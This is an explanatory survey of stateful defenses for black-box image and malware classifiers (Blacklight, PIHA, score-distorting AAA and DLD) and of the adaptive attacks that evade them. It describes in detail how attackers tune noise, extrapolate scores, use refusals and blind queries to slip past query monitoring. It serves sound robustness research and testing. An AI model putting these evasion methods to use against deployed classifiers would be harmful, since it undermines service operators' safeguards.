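# Testing stateful defenses with adaptive score-based and hard-label black-box attacks

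## How stateful defenses detect and reject similar queries

A stateful defense protects a machine-learning classifier by storing past queries and acting against any new query that is too similar to them. It suits classifiers that people use over the internet, where the operator sees every query and attackers must rely mostly on queries. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) introduced the idea for image classifiers. Other groups have since published faster or stricter versions, some of which stopped every attack in their designers' own tests. Those results depended heavily on which attacks were tested. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (Feng, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) tested four of these defenses against attacks that adapt to the defense as they run. For each defense,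 at least one attack succeeded on at least 99% of inputs.

### Adversarial examples and black-box access

Let x be an input such as an image. The classifier's score output, F(x), is a list of probabilities with one entry for each class. Its label output, f(x), is the class with the largest entry:

f(x) = argmaxᵢ F(x)ᵢ

Suppose the true label of a photograph x is y. An adversarial example is an altered copy x′ that meets two conditions:

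f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The perturbation budget ε keeps the change small enough that a person would still give the picture its original label. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack requires a particular wrong class t, so its first condition becomes f(x′) = t.

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change. Tests of stateful defenses mostly use the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value, or the normalized ℓ2 norm, the root-mean-square change over all pixel values. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) set ε to 0.05 for most of its tests, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, which is about 13 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. White-box attacks, where the attacker has the model's weights, usually have to stay within 0.03, but Li and colleagues found that many black-box attacks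 failed at 0.03 even without a defense.

A black-box attacker cannot see the model's weights and can only query the model through a service such as Clarifai, Amazon Rekognition or Google Cloud Vision. The attacker uploads an image and receives either the model's scores or only the predicted label.

An attacker can also succeed with almost no queries by training a substitute model, building the adversarial example on it offline, and sending the finished image to the real service once. A query history doesn't help against this attack, so Chen and colleagues and Li and colleagues both combine their detectors with ensemble adversarial training, which makes a classifier more robust by training it on adversarial examples, including ones built on other models.

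### Why a search by queries produces near-copies

With the weights in hand, an attacker can compute the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image most increases the classifier's error. Without them, the attacker has to estimate it by trial. NES, a widely used attack named after the "natural evolution strategies" method of optimization, adds random noise to the current image xₜ many times, queries each noisy copy, and averages the noise patterns with weights that depend on the results:

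gradient ≈ (1/σn) Σᵢ L(xₜ + σuᵢ, y) uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the i-th random pattern, n is the number of patterns, σ sets the strength of the noise, and L is the classifier's loss, which measures how wrong its answer is. The attacker takes a small step along the estimated gradient and starts again from the new image. The noise must be faint because a gradient describes the loss only very close to xₜ.

When the service returns only labels, the attacker needs still more copies. In the label-only version that Chen and colleagues tested, the attacker makes 4 noisy copies of the current image by default, then queries 50 random points around each and uses each label's share of the results in place of its score. One gradient estimate therefore takes 200 queries, which typically differ from the current image by only one or two thousandths of the pixel range.

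Some attacks don't use gradients but still send queries that are close together. The Boundary attack starts from an image that the classifier already misclassifies and moves it toward the original image in small steps, staying just on the wrong side of the decision boundary. HopSkipJump finds the boundary by binary search between two images, so the gap between successive queries halves each time.

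Li and colleagues ran eight attacks on a classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that the average ℓ2 distance between consecutive attack queries was 20 to 380 times smaller than between randomly paired ordinary images. Attacks also take many queries. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 color images in ten classes, a successful attack on an undefended model took an average of about 1,200 queries with HopSkipJump and about 12,600 with the score-based attack NES.

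A defender who judges each of these queries alone has little evidence of an attack, because each is a recognizable picture with faint noise, and many are only probes that the attacker never intends to use as the final adversarial example. Detectors that inspect single inputs had a poor record, so Chen and colleagues asked whether the whole sequence of queries could reveal the attack. A defender who stores earlier queries can easily spot two hundred nearly identical pictures in a row, but they don't prove an attack. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) gives the example of surveillance video, whose frames can look alike for hours and set off false alarms.

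### One query through the pipeline

Feng and colleagues describe stateful defenses as variations on a single pipeline. A user sends a photograph x, and a feature extractor h converts it into a compact form, either a vector of numbers or a hash (a short code computed from the data by a fixed procedure). The defense keeps a record of past queries, called the query store. The similarity procedure measures the distance from h(x) to the entries in the store and returns either the distance to the nearest entry or the average distance to several near entries. The defense also adds the new query to the store.

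If the distance falls below the similarity threshold τ, the defense declares a collision and either refuses to answer or bans the account. Otherwise the classifier receives the photograph and the user gets the normal output. A higher τ makes the defense stricter because queries collide at greater distances, but it also causes more benign queries to collide.

Stateful defenses use a feature extractor partly for speed. Li and colleagues needed 23 minutes to compare one 224 × 224 image with a million stored images pixel by pixel. Comparing compact features is faster, but the features only approximate the similarity that the defender cares about. Lee and colleagues point out that an attacker can look for pairs of images that are close by the intended measure but far apart by the approximation, and they used this method to build a lightweight attack on Blacklight.

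Later designs keep much of this structure. *AdvQDet* (2024) also searches the history for the most similar past query, while *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues that comparing queries one pair at a time is unstable and easy to evade.

### The original detector

Chen and colleagues assume a service on which every user needs an account and each new account requires something such as a valid phone number or credit card. Their detector keeps a separate history for each account.

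They rejected plain pixel distance for the comparison, since a slight rotation or shift changes many pixel values at once and would let an attacker slip through. Storing whole images would also take space and put users' privacy at risk. Their feature extractor is a small neural network, the similarity encoder, that maps each image to a vector of 256 numbers. They trained it with a contrastive loss on pairs of images:

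loss = ‖eᵢ − eₚ‖² + max(0, m² − ‖eⱼ − eₙ‖²)

The first term pulls together eᵢ and eₚ, the vectors for an image and a transformed version of it, for example rotated, shifted or brightened. The second term pushes apart eⱼ and eₙ, the vectors for two different images, until the distance between them is at least the margin m = √10.

For each new query, the detector finds the 50 nearest vectors in that account's history and averages their distances from the query. If the average is below a threshold, the detector reports an attack. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of the training images would trigger an alarm if they arrived as queries in random order. After an alarm, the detector can clear the account's history, and the operator bans the account either immediately or after a random number of further queries. The random delay prevents the attacker from telling which query triggered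 the alarm.

Unmodified attacks on this detector still found an adversarial example every time, so the number of alarms is a more useful measure of the defense than the attack success rate. Label-only NES needed 325,200 queries on average and set off 6,377 alarms, and the Boundary attack needed 14,720 queries and set off 288. Both attacks set off about one alarm every 51 queries. The detector needs 50 stored neighbors before it can evaluate a query, so it raised alarms almost as early as it could.

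Each alarm gets the attacker's account banned, so the strength of the protection depends on how expensive new accounts are. Li and colleagues show a run in which the attacker changed accounts after every ban, and the classifier answered 322 of 328 attack queries. Pooling all users' queries into one history would stop attackers from evading detection this way, but the search slows down as the history grows. With a million stored CIFAR-10 images, Li and colleagues measured 12 seconds per query, compared with 50 milliseconds for the classifier itself.

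### Blacklight

Li and colleagues designed Blacklight to quickly search a single store that covers all users. It replaces the neural encoder with a fingerprint of 50 hashes, which it computes in four steps.

1. **Quantize the pixels.** Blacklight adds a secret random "salt" image to the query and rounds the result down to coarse levels: Q(x) = ⌊((x + salt) mod 255) / q⌋. With the default q = 50 only six levels remain, so most tiny changes vanish. The salt hides where one level ends and the next begins.
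2. **Cut the image into overlapping segments.** It lays the pixel values out in one long row and slides a window along it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a window of 20 values that moves one place at a time gives 3,053 segments. For ImageNet the window is 50 values long.
3. **Hash each segment.** A one-way function such as SHA-3, with another secret salt, turns each segment into a number. Changing one value in a segment changes its hash completely, and nobody can work backward from the hash to the segment.
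4. **Keep the top 50 hashes in numerical order.** Since hash values are effectively random, this amounts to a random sample of segments, but two nearly identical images yield nearly the same sample.

Blacklight flags a query that shares more than 25 of its 50 hashes with any stored fingerprint. Feng and colleagues express the same rule as a threshold of τ = 0.5 on the normalized distance, which is the fraction of hashes that do not match.

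A simplified example uses a row of 12 pixels, a window of 3, a fingerprint of 4 invented three-digit hashes, and no salt. Image A is in the store, and image B is a copy of it in which no pixel differs by more than two brightness steps.

| | Stored image A | New image B |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | 12, 60, 71, 130, 205, 149, 180, 230, 160, 90, 30, 5 | 14, 58, 73, 129, 207, 151, 178, 231, 158, 92, 28, 6 |
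| After quantization (q = 50) | 0 1 1 2 4 **2** 3 4 3 1 0 0 | 0 1 1 2 4 **3** 3 4 3 1 0 0 |
| Hashes of the 10 segments | 417, 962, 238, **881, 105, 350**, 793, 526, 904, 671 | 417, 962, 238, **144, 589, 312**, 793, 526, 904, 671 |
| Fingerprint (4 largest) | 962, 904, 881, 793 | 962, 904, 793, 671 |

All 12 pixels changed, but only the sixth crossed a level boundary, going from 149 to 151, so only the three segments containing it changed, out of ten. The fingerprints still share three of their four hashes (962, 904 and 793), which makes the distance 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. The defense rejects B because this is below the threshold of 0.5. An unrelated picture would probably share no hashes, giving a distance of 1, and the defense would pass it to the classifier.

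The same reasoning gives a rough estimate for a full CIFAR-10 image. With a random salt, a shift of δ brightness steps moves a pixel value across a boundary with probability of about δ/50. NES noise with σ = 0.001 shifts a value by 0.2 steps on average, so about 0.4% of values cross a boundary and about 8% of the 20-value segments change. About 46 of the 50 hashes stay the same, so the query collides. At σ = 0.05, about 99% of segments change and the noisy copy passes as a new image. Queries stop colliding at around σ = 0.008, where half the segments change. But stronger noise also makes the attacker's gradient estimate less accurate.

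The lookup is fast because Blacklight files each query under each of its 50 hashes. To check a new query, it retrieves the entries filed under the same hashes and finds the past query that shares the most hashes. With a million stored fingerprints, this took 4 to 8 milliseconds for a CIFAR-10 image. In tests on four image datasets, Blacklight first detected seven of the eight attacks within eight queries on average. The Boundary attack took 18 to 42 queries to detect because it approaches the original image more slowly.

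Blacklight rejects colliding queries but does not ban the account that sent them. Li and colleagues reasoned that a banned attacker would open another account, and that an innocent user flagged by mistake loses only one answer when the query is rejected. Because storage is finite, the operator clears the store periodically, for example once a day.

### PIHA and IIoT-SDA

PIHA (Choi, Shin and Choi, 2023) also uses hashes, but perceptual ones, which are meant to stay similar when an image changes in ways that people barely notice. As Feng and colleagues describe it, PIHA first smooths the image with a low-pass filter and converts it to a color format that separates brightness from color. It then divides the image into blocks, 7 × 7 by default, and hashes each one with Local Binary Patterns, a method that records whether the pixels around a point are brighter or darker than that point. Like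 Blacklight, PIHA keeps one store of hashes for all users, searches it for the single nearest hash, and rejects any query that collides.

*IIoT Deep Malware Threat Hunting* (Esmaeili, Azmoodeh and colleagues, 2022) applies the approach to programs instead of photographs. Its classifier looks for malware on industrial internet-connected devices, and the attacker wants a malicious program to pass as harmless. Esmaeili and colleagues call the method stateful query analysis; Feng and colleagues call it IIoT-SDA. It arranges a program's bytes in a grid, like a gray-scale picture, and passes the grid through a neural encoder trained with a contrastive loss. The defense compares each query with its 11 nearest neighbors from the same account and rejects it on a collision. A new account therefore starts with an empty history, as it does with the original detector. Esmaeili and colleagues reported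 a detection rate of 93.1%.

The thresholds below are the defaults Feng and colleagues used. Each applies to its own defense's distance measure, so comparing PIHA's 0.05 with Blacklight's 0.5 does not show which defense is stricter.

| Defense | Feature extractor | Query store | Distance | Default τ | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | Neural encoder | Per account | ℓ2, 50 nearest neighbors | 1.44 | Ban account |
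| Blacklight | 50 hashes of quantized pixel segments | All users | Normalized Hamming, nearest neighbor | 0.5 | Reject query |
| PIHA | Perceptual hash | All users | Normalized Hamming, nearest neighbor | 0.05 | Reject query |
| IIoT-SDA | Neural encoder | Per account | ℓ2, 11 nearest neighbors | 0.21 | Reject query |

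## What an attacker learns from scores, labels and rejections

Black-box attacks differ mainly in which part of the service's response they use. A score-based attack uses the class probabilities F(x), or other scores the service returns instead. A hard-label attack uses only the predicted class f(x). A stateful defense can also reject a query, and attackers can use the rejection as information too.

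### Scores and labels

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to mislabel x, a photograph of a cat. The attacker sends two copies with opposite noise, x + σu and x − σu, and the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.81 for the first and 0.79 for the second. From these scores the attacker learns that moving along −u lowers the probability of "cat". With σ = 0.001, the slope along u is (0.81 − 0.79)/0.002 = 10. An attacker who sees only labels receives "cat" twice and can't tell which direction lowers that probability.

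A label among K classes carries at most log₂ K bits, or 3.3 bits for CIFAR-10 and about 10 bits for ImageNet. In practice it carries much less, because the attacker can usually predict it. An untargeted attacker only needs to know whether the label is still "cat", which is at most one bit. If the classifier still labels 99 out of 100 nearby copies "cat", each answer carries about 0.08 bits on average. An answer carries a full bit only when both outcomes are equally likely, which happens at the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Scores, by contrast, vary almost everywhere, even far from any boundary.

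Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, measured how many queries a targeted attack on an ImageNet classifier needs at ε = 0.05, depending on what the classifier returns. The median successful attack took 11,550 queries with all the scores (99.2% of attacks succeeded), 49,624 with only the top class and its score (93.6%), and 2.7 million with only the label (90%). Part of the gap comes from the label-only method they used, since later hard-label attacks need far fewer queries. The second case resembles some real services, such as Google Cloud Vision, which returned confidence scores for a few top classes that did not add up to one.

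### NES and Square

NES sends its noisy copies in pairs, as in the cat example. Let p(x) be the score of the true class. One round of the untargeted attack has two steps.

1. Query n pairs of noisy copies, xₜ + σuᵢ and xₜ − σuᵢ, and estimate the gradient of the true class's score from the differences: g = (1/2nσ) Σᵢ [p(xₜ + σuᵢ) − p(xₜ − σuᵢ)] uᵢ
2. Move each pixel value a fixed distance η against the sign of its gradient, then clip the result so that no value is more than ε from the original: xₜ₊₁ = Π_ε(xₜ − η · sign(g))

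The clipping, written Π_ε, is called projection. *NATTACK* (2019) describes the procedure as a search for the lowest true-class score inside a small region around the original image. A targeted attacker raises the score of the target class instead. The service receives a tight cluster of 2n queries around xₜ, then another cluster one step away. An attacker limited to Q queries can take Q/(2n) steps, so using a larger n to estimate the gradient more accurately leaves fewer steps.

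Square doesn't estimate a gradient. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, built it on random search: change something at random, and keep the change if it helps. The attacker judges each change by the margin, the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class:

M(x) = p(x) − max over k ≠ y of F(x)ₖ

The margin is positive while the classifier is right and negative once the attack has succeeded. Square first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifted by +ε or −ε in every color channel. At each iteration, it picks a square at a random position, sets every color channel inside it to +ε or −ε from the original, and queries the classifier with the new image. The attacker keeps the new image only if the margin has fallen.

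The squares start at 5% of the image's area, about 50 pixels on a side for a 224 × 224 image, and shrink on a fixed schedule to about 3 pixels. Against ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, at ε = 0.05, Square succeeded on every image, averaging 73 queries with a median of 11. Changing the same number of scattered pixels instead of a square took 339 queries on average. On another network, VGG-16, the median was one query, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images.

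Unlike an NES query, each Square query differs from the current best image only within one square, where a pixel value can change by 2ε, or about 25 brightness steps. This large change does little to hide the query from Blacklight. On a CIFAR-10 image, the first squares are 7 pixels wide and touch at most about a fifth of the 20-value segments, depending on how the pixel values are ordered. Roughly 40 of the 50 hashes stay the same, and 26 matches are enough for a collision.

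### Why hard-label attacks start from a misclassified image

A score-based attack usually starts at the original image, because even there small changes to the image change the scores. Small changes to the original all get the same label, so they don't show a hard-label attacker which direction to move. A hard-label attack therefore usually starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and brings it closer to the original while keeping the label wrong. For an untargeted attack, the starting image can be the original blended with more and more random noise until the label changes. For a targeted attack, it can be any picture of the target class.

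A score-based attack keeps its image within the perturbation budget ε of the original and succeeds when the label changes. A hard-label attack instead keeps the image misclassified while reducing its distance from the original, and succeeds when that distance falls below ε. If it runs out of queries before then, the image it returns is still misclassified but too far from the original to count as a success.

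In one exception, Ilyas and colleagues could see only the top class and its score, so their targeted attack also started from a picture of the target class. Otherwise, the service would not have returned a score for that class.

### Boundary, HopSkipJump, QEBA and SurFree

As Chen, Carlini and Wagner describe it, the Boundary attack alternates between two moves. The inward move takes the current image x′ a small fraction β of the way to the original image x, giving x′ + β(x − x′). The sideways move adds a random change at right angles to that direction. The attacker keeps a change only if the label is still wrong, and adjusts the step sizes according to how often recent changes have worked.

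The Boundary attack throws away every change that restores the correct label. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used those answers as well. They record each answer as a number:

φ(x′) = +1 if f(x′) ≠ y, and −1 otherwise

HopSkipJump then repeats three steps.

1. **Find the boundary.** Run a binary search between the misclassified image and the original until the gap is tiny.
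2. **Estimate the gradient.** From the boundary point xₜ, query B nearby points in random directions u_b of length one, and average the directions according to the answers: g = (1/(B − 1)) Σ_b [φ(xₜ + δu_b) − φ̄] u_b
3. **Take a step.** Move along g by ‖xₜ − x‖/√t, halving the step until the new image is misclassified.

Here φ̄ is the average of the B answers. Subtracting it reduces the error when the search stops slightly to one side of the boundary and one answer becomes more common. Far from the boundary, all the answers agree, so every bracketed term is zero and so is the estimate. The third stage steps away from the boundary at right angles, so the next search, which heads straight for the original, meets the boundary at a point closer to the original.

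The number of probes B starts at 100 and grows with √t. The probe distance δ is the distance to the original divided by the number of pixel values, so for a CIFAR-10 image it is about 1/3,072 of that distance. If the current image is 3 units of ℓ2 distance away, each probe shifts the pixel values by only about 0.004 brightness steps. If a service accepts only 8-bit image files, nearly all of these probes would round to the same image, so an attacker needs a larger δ.

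Untargeted HopSkipJump reached a median ℓ2 distance of 0.56 from the original image with 1,000 queries per image on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with 2.78 for the Boundary attack. After 20,000 queries, the distances had fallen to 0.13 and 0.27. A test with a small query budget can therefore make the same classifier look much more robust to one attack than to the other.

QEBA changes HopSkipJump's gradient estimate by drawing the noise from a subspace with fewer dimensions than the image has pixel values, according to Feng and colleagues. The noise is u_b = Wv_b, where v_b is a short random vector and the matrix W turns it into a full-sized noise pattern. A hundred random directions cover a good part of a space with a few hundred dimensions but very little of one with 3,072. The saving in queries depends on the subspace containing much of the true gradient.

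SurFree avoids gradient estimates altogether. It tries random directions v from the original and looks for the one along which the boundary is closest, using the geometry of the boundary to guide the choice. The quantity it tries to make small is

r(v) = the smallest r for which f(x + rv) ≠ y

A binary search can measure r(v) from labels alone. SurFree does not query clusters of noisy copies, but the successive points it queries in a search along one direction still get closer together.

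### Refusals

When a stateful defense refuses a query, the attacker learns that the query's features lie within τ of an entry in the store, but learns nothing about the classifier. The attacker can choose that entry by sending an image first, then send copies of it with different amounts of noise to find out roughly how much noise a query needs to avoid a collision. Feng and colleagues based their adaptive attacks on this information, and later sections explain how the attacks use it with scores and with labels. But refused queries count against the query budget and also go into the store.

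A test program needs to treat a refusal as a separate outcome. If the program records it as an empty label and then checks whether the label differs from y, every refusal is counted as a misclassification. HopSkipJump would set φ = +1 for each refusal and follow the defense's boundary instead of the classifier's.

An account ban also leaks information, because the attacker sees which query triggered it. Chen, Carlini and Wagner calculated that an attacker could learn roughly 5.6 bits about their defense's similarity encoder from each account, using about 68 queries. The first 50 queries fill the account's history, and the attacker chooses each later query to have about a 1 in 18 chance of causing a ban.

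One version of the delayed ban waits until the account's number of queries reaches the next power of two. If no user sends more than 2²⁰ queries, there are only 21 possible moments for a ban, so each ban reveals at most log₂ 21 ≈ 4.4 bits. The delay also gives the attacker more queries per account, so a direct attack might need only half as many accounts. A defense could hide collisions completely by returning a made-up label, but then an innocent user whose query collides would get a wrong answer without warning.

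### Defenses that distort the scores

A defender can also interfere with the scores themselves. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, proposed a defense, AAA, that changes the scores after the classifier has computed them but keeps the predicted label. It works on the logits, the raw class scores before their conversion into probabilities, and divides the margin M into intervals of width w = 6. In its linear version, AAA reverses the margin inside each interval:

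reported margin = 2w⌊M/w⌋ + w − M

For an image with a true margin of 5, the attacker sees a margin of 1. If a change lowers the true margin to 3, the reported margin rises to 3, and an attack such as Square discards the change. The top class stays the same because a true margin between 0 and 6 produces a reported margin in the same range. AAA also adjusts the logits so that the reported confidence matches the classifier's actual accuracy more closely.

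On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the Square attack with 2,500 queries reduced an undefended network's accuracy from 94.8% to 0.09%. Under the same attack, accuracy was 80.6% with AAA and 67.4% for an adversarially trained network, which also had a lower natural accuracy of 87.0%.

An attacker who knows about the reversal can look for higher margins instead of lower ones. Chen, Huang and colleagues therefore added a version that follows a sine curve, so that the reported margin moves with the true margin in some places and against it in others. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) got around this version too. Their attack looks for lower margins until it stops making progress, then for higher margins until it stops again, and keeps alternating.

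Their own defense, Dashed Line Defense (DLD), replaces the smooth curve with jumps. Let b = w⌊M/w⌋ be the lower end of the interval. DLD reports one of two values:

- upper branch: b + hw + (1 − h)(M − b)
- lower branch: b + hw − h(M − b)

The defaults are w = 6 and h = 0.3. The branch depends on where the true margin falls within the interval, which DLD cuts into narrow bands, each 2% of the interval wide, that alternate between upper and lower. Small improvements can then trap the attacker:

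| True margin | Branch | Reported margin | Square's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | Upper | 4.53 | Current image |
| 3.8 | Lower | 0.66 | Keep |
| 3.7 | Upper | 4.39 | Discard |
| 3.6 | Lower | 0.72 | Discard |

Once the attacker has accepted 0.66, every better image in the same interval has a higher reported margin. The attacker can escape only by jumping past zero, which already changes the label. An attacker who searches for higher margins has the same problem with the branches exchanged.

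Fu and colleagues also prove a bound for a version that picks the upper branch at random with probability q. If the true margin starts at w or more and no single change can move it by more than e, an unmodified search succeeds with probability at most q^⌊(w − e)/e⌋, even with unlimited queries. For w = 6, e = 0.5 and q = 0.5, this is 0.5¹¹, or about 0.05%. Not all real images meet these conditions, and the unmodified attack still succeeded on more than a quarter of images for one of the networks tested.

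The experiments used 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images, ε = 0.05 and 2,500 queries. Fu and colleagues ran four versions of Square: the unmodified attack, one with alternating directions, and two that sometimes accept a worse image, each under a different rule. The figures below are accuracies under attack.

| Defense | WideResNet-50, unmodified Square | WideResNet-50, lowest of four | MaxViT-T, unmodified Square | MaxViT-T, lowest of four |
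|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 1.6% | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| AAA, linear | 73.4% | 22.2% | 91.9% | 40.6% |
| AAA, sine | 52.4% | 36.8% | 70.5% | 56.3% |
| DLD | 72.3% | 60.9% | 91.0% | 81.4% |

The linear version of AAA looks slightly better than DLD in the unmodified test and far worse once the attacker adapts.

### Why a test needs both kinds of attack

Neither group ran a hard-label attack on its defended models. Fu and colleagues used only Square and put hard-label attacks outside their scope because DLD never changes a label, so it doesn't affect them. Chen, Huang and colleagues say that AAA does not apply to hard-label attacks either. They ran one, RamBo, but only on the undefended CIFAR-10 network, to show that it was too slow to be a serious threat. With 2,500 queries and an ℓ2 limit of 1.5, the network kept 94.1% accuracy against RamBo and only 0.3% against Square.

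At a limit of 2.5, however, RamBo cut the undefended network's accuracy to 10.4%. AAA leaves the labels practically unchanged, so RamBo should do about as well against the defended network. The defended network's reported accuracy under Square was 63.5%, so a score-based test alone would have given a figure about six times too high. A limit of 2.5 is fairly large, about 11 brightness steps per pixel value on average. At the smaller limits of 0.5 to 1.5, Square was the more damaging attack even with AAA in place.

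DLD probably has the same weakness. On an undefended ResNet-50, HopSkipJump reached a median ℓ∞ distance of 0.057 after 1,000 queries and 0.017 after 5,000. The latter is well within Fu and colleagues' budget of 0.05, although they stopped at 2,500 queries and used other networks. Their 60.9% therefore applies to attackers who rely on the scores, and an attacker with a few thousand more queries could do without them.

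Chen, Huang and colleagues argue that attackers do not need slower hard-label attacks when a service returns scores. This holds only while the scores are useful, since distorting them gives the attacker a reason to switch to hard-label attacks. If a service with a stateful defense also rounds or alters its scores, score-based attacks may fail because of the altered scores, and the tester may wrongly attribute the failure to the query store.

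Testing only with labels can mislead in the other direction. Chen, Carlini and Wagner designed and tested the original detector for label-only access, and they show in an appendix that it doesn't carry over to scores. Instead of querying x, the attacker picks a random direction r, queries two points farther away, and extends the line between their scores back to x:

F(x) ≈ F(x + dr) + (d/e)[F(x + dr) − F(x + (d + e)r)]

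The distance d is large enough to avoid the detector, and e is the small gap between the two points. If d is five times e and the scores are 0.70 and 0.68, the estimate for x is 0.70 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.80. The method works because classifiers are often almost linear over short distances, and it allowed the score-based version of NES to succeed against the detector. An attacker can't extrapolate this way from two identical labels, because they don't show how the score changes between the points.

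Li and colleagues' first tests of Blacklight already covered both score-based and hard-label access, and for each they used some attacks that estimate gradients and some that don't. The two types of attack produce different query patterns, so it makes sense to test a stateful defense against both. A defense tuned to catch dense clusters of noisy copies may miss a search that moves in larger jumps.

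Score-based tests are largely irrelevant to a service that returns only labels. An attack that reads scores the service never sends isn't a real threat to it, so the attack's success shouldn't lower the service's robust accuracy. The method behind the attack can still matter, because the label-only version of NES estimates the missing scores from labels. These estimates take many more queries, so the tester has to run that version instead of assuming it will do as well as the score-based one.

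A defense offered for classifiers in general needs testing against score-based attacks, even though some services return only labels, because many others return scores and a label-only service may add a confidence value later. Results for the two kinds of access then belong in separate columns. A defense for services that return scores also needs testing against hard-label attacks, because anyone who receives the scores can work out the label and run every one of those attacks.

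## Why standard attacks overstate robustness

Running both score-based and hard-label attacks is not enough if each one runs with its default settings. Robust accuracy is a claim about every attack within the stated limits, and a tester can only run a few of them. Let 𝒜 be the set of all attacks that respect the limits. Let cᵢ(A) be 1 if the system still classifies input i correctly after attack A, and 0 if it doesn't. Over N inputs,

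robust accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ min over A ∈ 𝒜 of cᵢ(A)

The tester takes the minimum over a handful of attacks instead of all of 𝒜, so every measured figure is an upper bound on the true robustness. One successful attack proves that an input is vulnerable, but an input that survives every attack tested may still be vulnerable to a different attack or to the same attack with other settings.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) calls robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. Random testing is poor evidence of this. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, while an attacker searches for one deliberately.

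Unmodified attacks are likely to overstate robustness especially badly when the defense is stateful. On a classifier without a query store, near-identical queries carry no penalty and give the most accurate gradient estimate, so NES uses very faint noise by default. Li and colleagues built Blacklight around the small distances they measured between such queries. A test with default NES therefore mostly confirms that Blacklight detects the kind of queries it was designed to detect, and an attacker who knows about the query store has no reason to keep the default noise level.

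Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defense works, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. They consider resisting an attacker who is unaware of the defense the bare minimum. The defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and attackers can't extract it with queries. Blacklight's random salts plausibly qualify, so a tester can use the quantization step, window length and threshold when designing an attack, but not the salts.

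### Thirteen defenses and their adaptive tests

Adaptive tests can also overstate robustness. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defenses from three leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all of the designers had already run adaptive attacks on their own defenses. Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen, and in most cases reduced accuracy to that of a baseline model. Every group of designers acknowledged that the new attacks worked, except one that did not reply.

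The new attacks used well-known tools and were simpler than the designers' own. A common mistake in the original tests was to reuse, unchanged, an adaptive attack that had defeated an earlier defense. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defenses and that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. A fixed set of attacks may therefore not be a sufficient test of stateful defenses either.

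Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas, so they are not a random sample. The papers proposing these defenses also all claimed white-box robustness, and an attacker who can only send queries has much less information about the model. The study is therefore better evidence about how to test a stateful defense than about how likely one is to fail.

Designers still test new defenses with existing adaptive attacks. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) presents a defense that distorts the returned scores, tests it against two such attacks, and reports the more successful attack's result as its main figure. Reporting the result that is worse for the defense is good practice. But one of the two attacks had little chance of succeeding, because it averages repeated answers to cancel out randomness, and this defense adds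 a deterministic bias, which averaging does not remove.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* tests a new stateful defense against the adaptive attack by Feng and colleagues, which succeeded only by adding a substantial amount of noise. The defense's designers argue that its detection criteria are strict enough to force any adaptive attack to do the same. They may be right, but the result of one attack is weak evidence for a claim about all adaptive attacks. The same doubt applies to the defenses from 2024 and 2025 that resisted existing adaptive attacks. Other researchers re-tested those defenses in 2026.

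### Query blinding

Chen and colleagues also tried to break their own detector, and query blinding was the most effective strategy they found. The attacker wants the classifier's answer for an image x without sending x or anything close to it. A blinding function b chooses substitutes at random, and a revealing function R estimates the answer for x from the answers for the substitutes:

b(x; s) = {x′₀, …, x′ₙ}, with each x′ᵢ at least a set distance from x

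R(f(x′₀), …, f(x′ₙ)) ≈ f(x)

Here s is the random seed. The extrapolation from two distant points described earlier fits this definition, since R extends a line between two scores. But in most of their tests, Chen and colleagues sent one substitute and used its label as the label of x.

They tried eight transformations: uniform noise, Gaussian noise, shifting, rotating, cropping, scaling the pixel values, changing the brightness, and changing the contrast. Adding 0.05 to every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image moves it an ℓ2 distance of 0.05 × √3,072 ≈ 2.77, but the picture looks almost the same and usually keeps its label.

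Chen and colleagues added these transformations to label-only NES. They also queried 2 points around each noisy copy instead of 50, which cut the number of queries per gradient estimate from 200 to 8. The mild transformations moved an image by 2.32 on average and the strong ones by 5.10. The table shows selected results, with average query and alarm counts.

| Attack on the original detector | Success rate | Queries | Alarms | Queries per alarm |
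|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified NES | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 | 51 |
| Gaussian noise, mild | 0% | – | – | – |
| Rotation, mild | 7% | 10,200 | 198 | 52 |
| Brightness, mild | 55% | 13,500 | 264 | 51 |
| Brightness, strong | 43% | 24,500 | 481 | 51 |
| Learned transformation | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 138 |

NES blinded with mild brightness changes triggered 264 alarms, compared with 6,377 for unmodified NES, because it used fewer queries for each gradient estimate. Unmodified NES made about 1,600 estimates of 200 queries each, and the blinded version made about 1,700 of 8 queries each. The brightness changes didn't hide the queries, since the detector still raised an alarm every 51 queries, about as often as it can.

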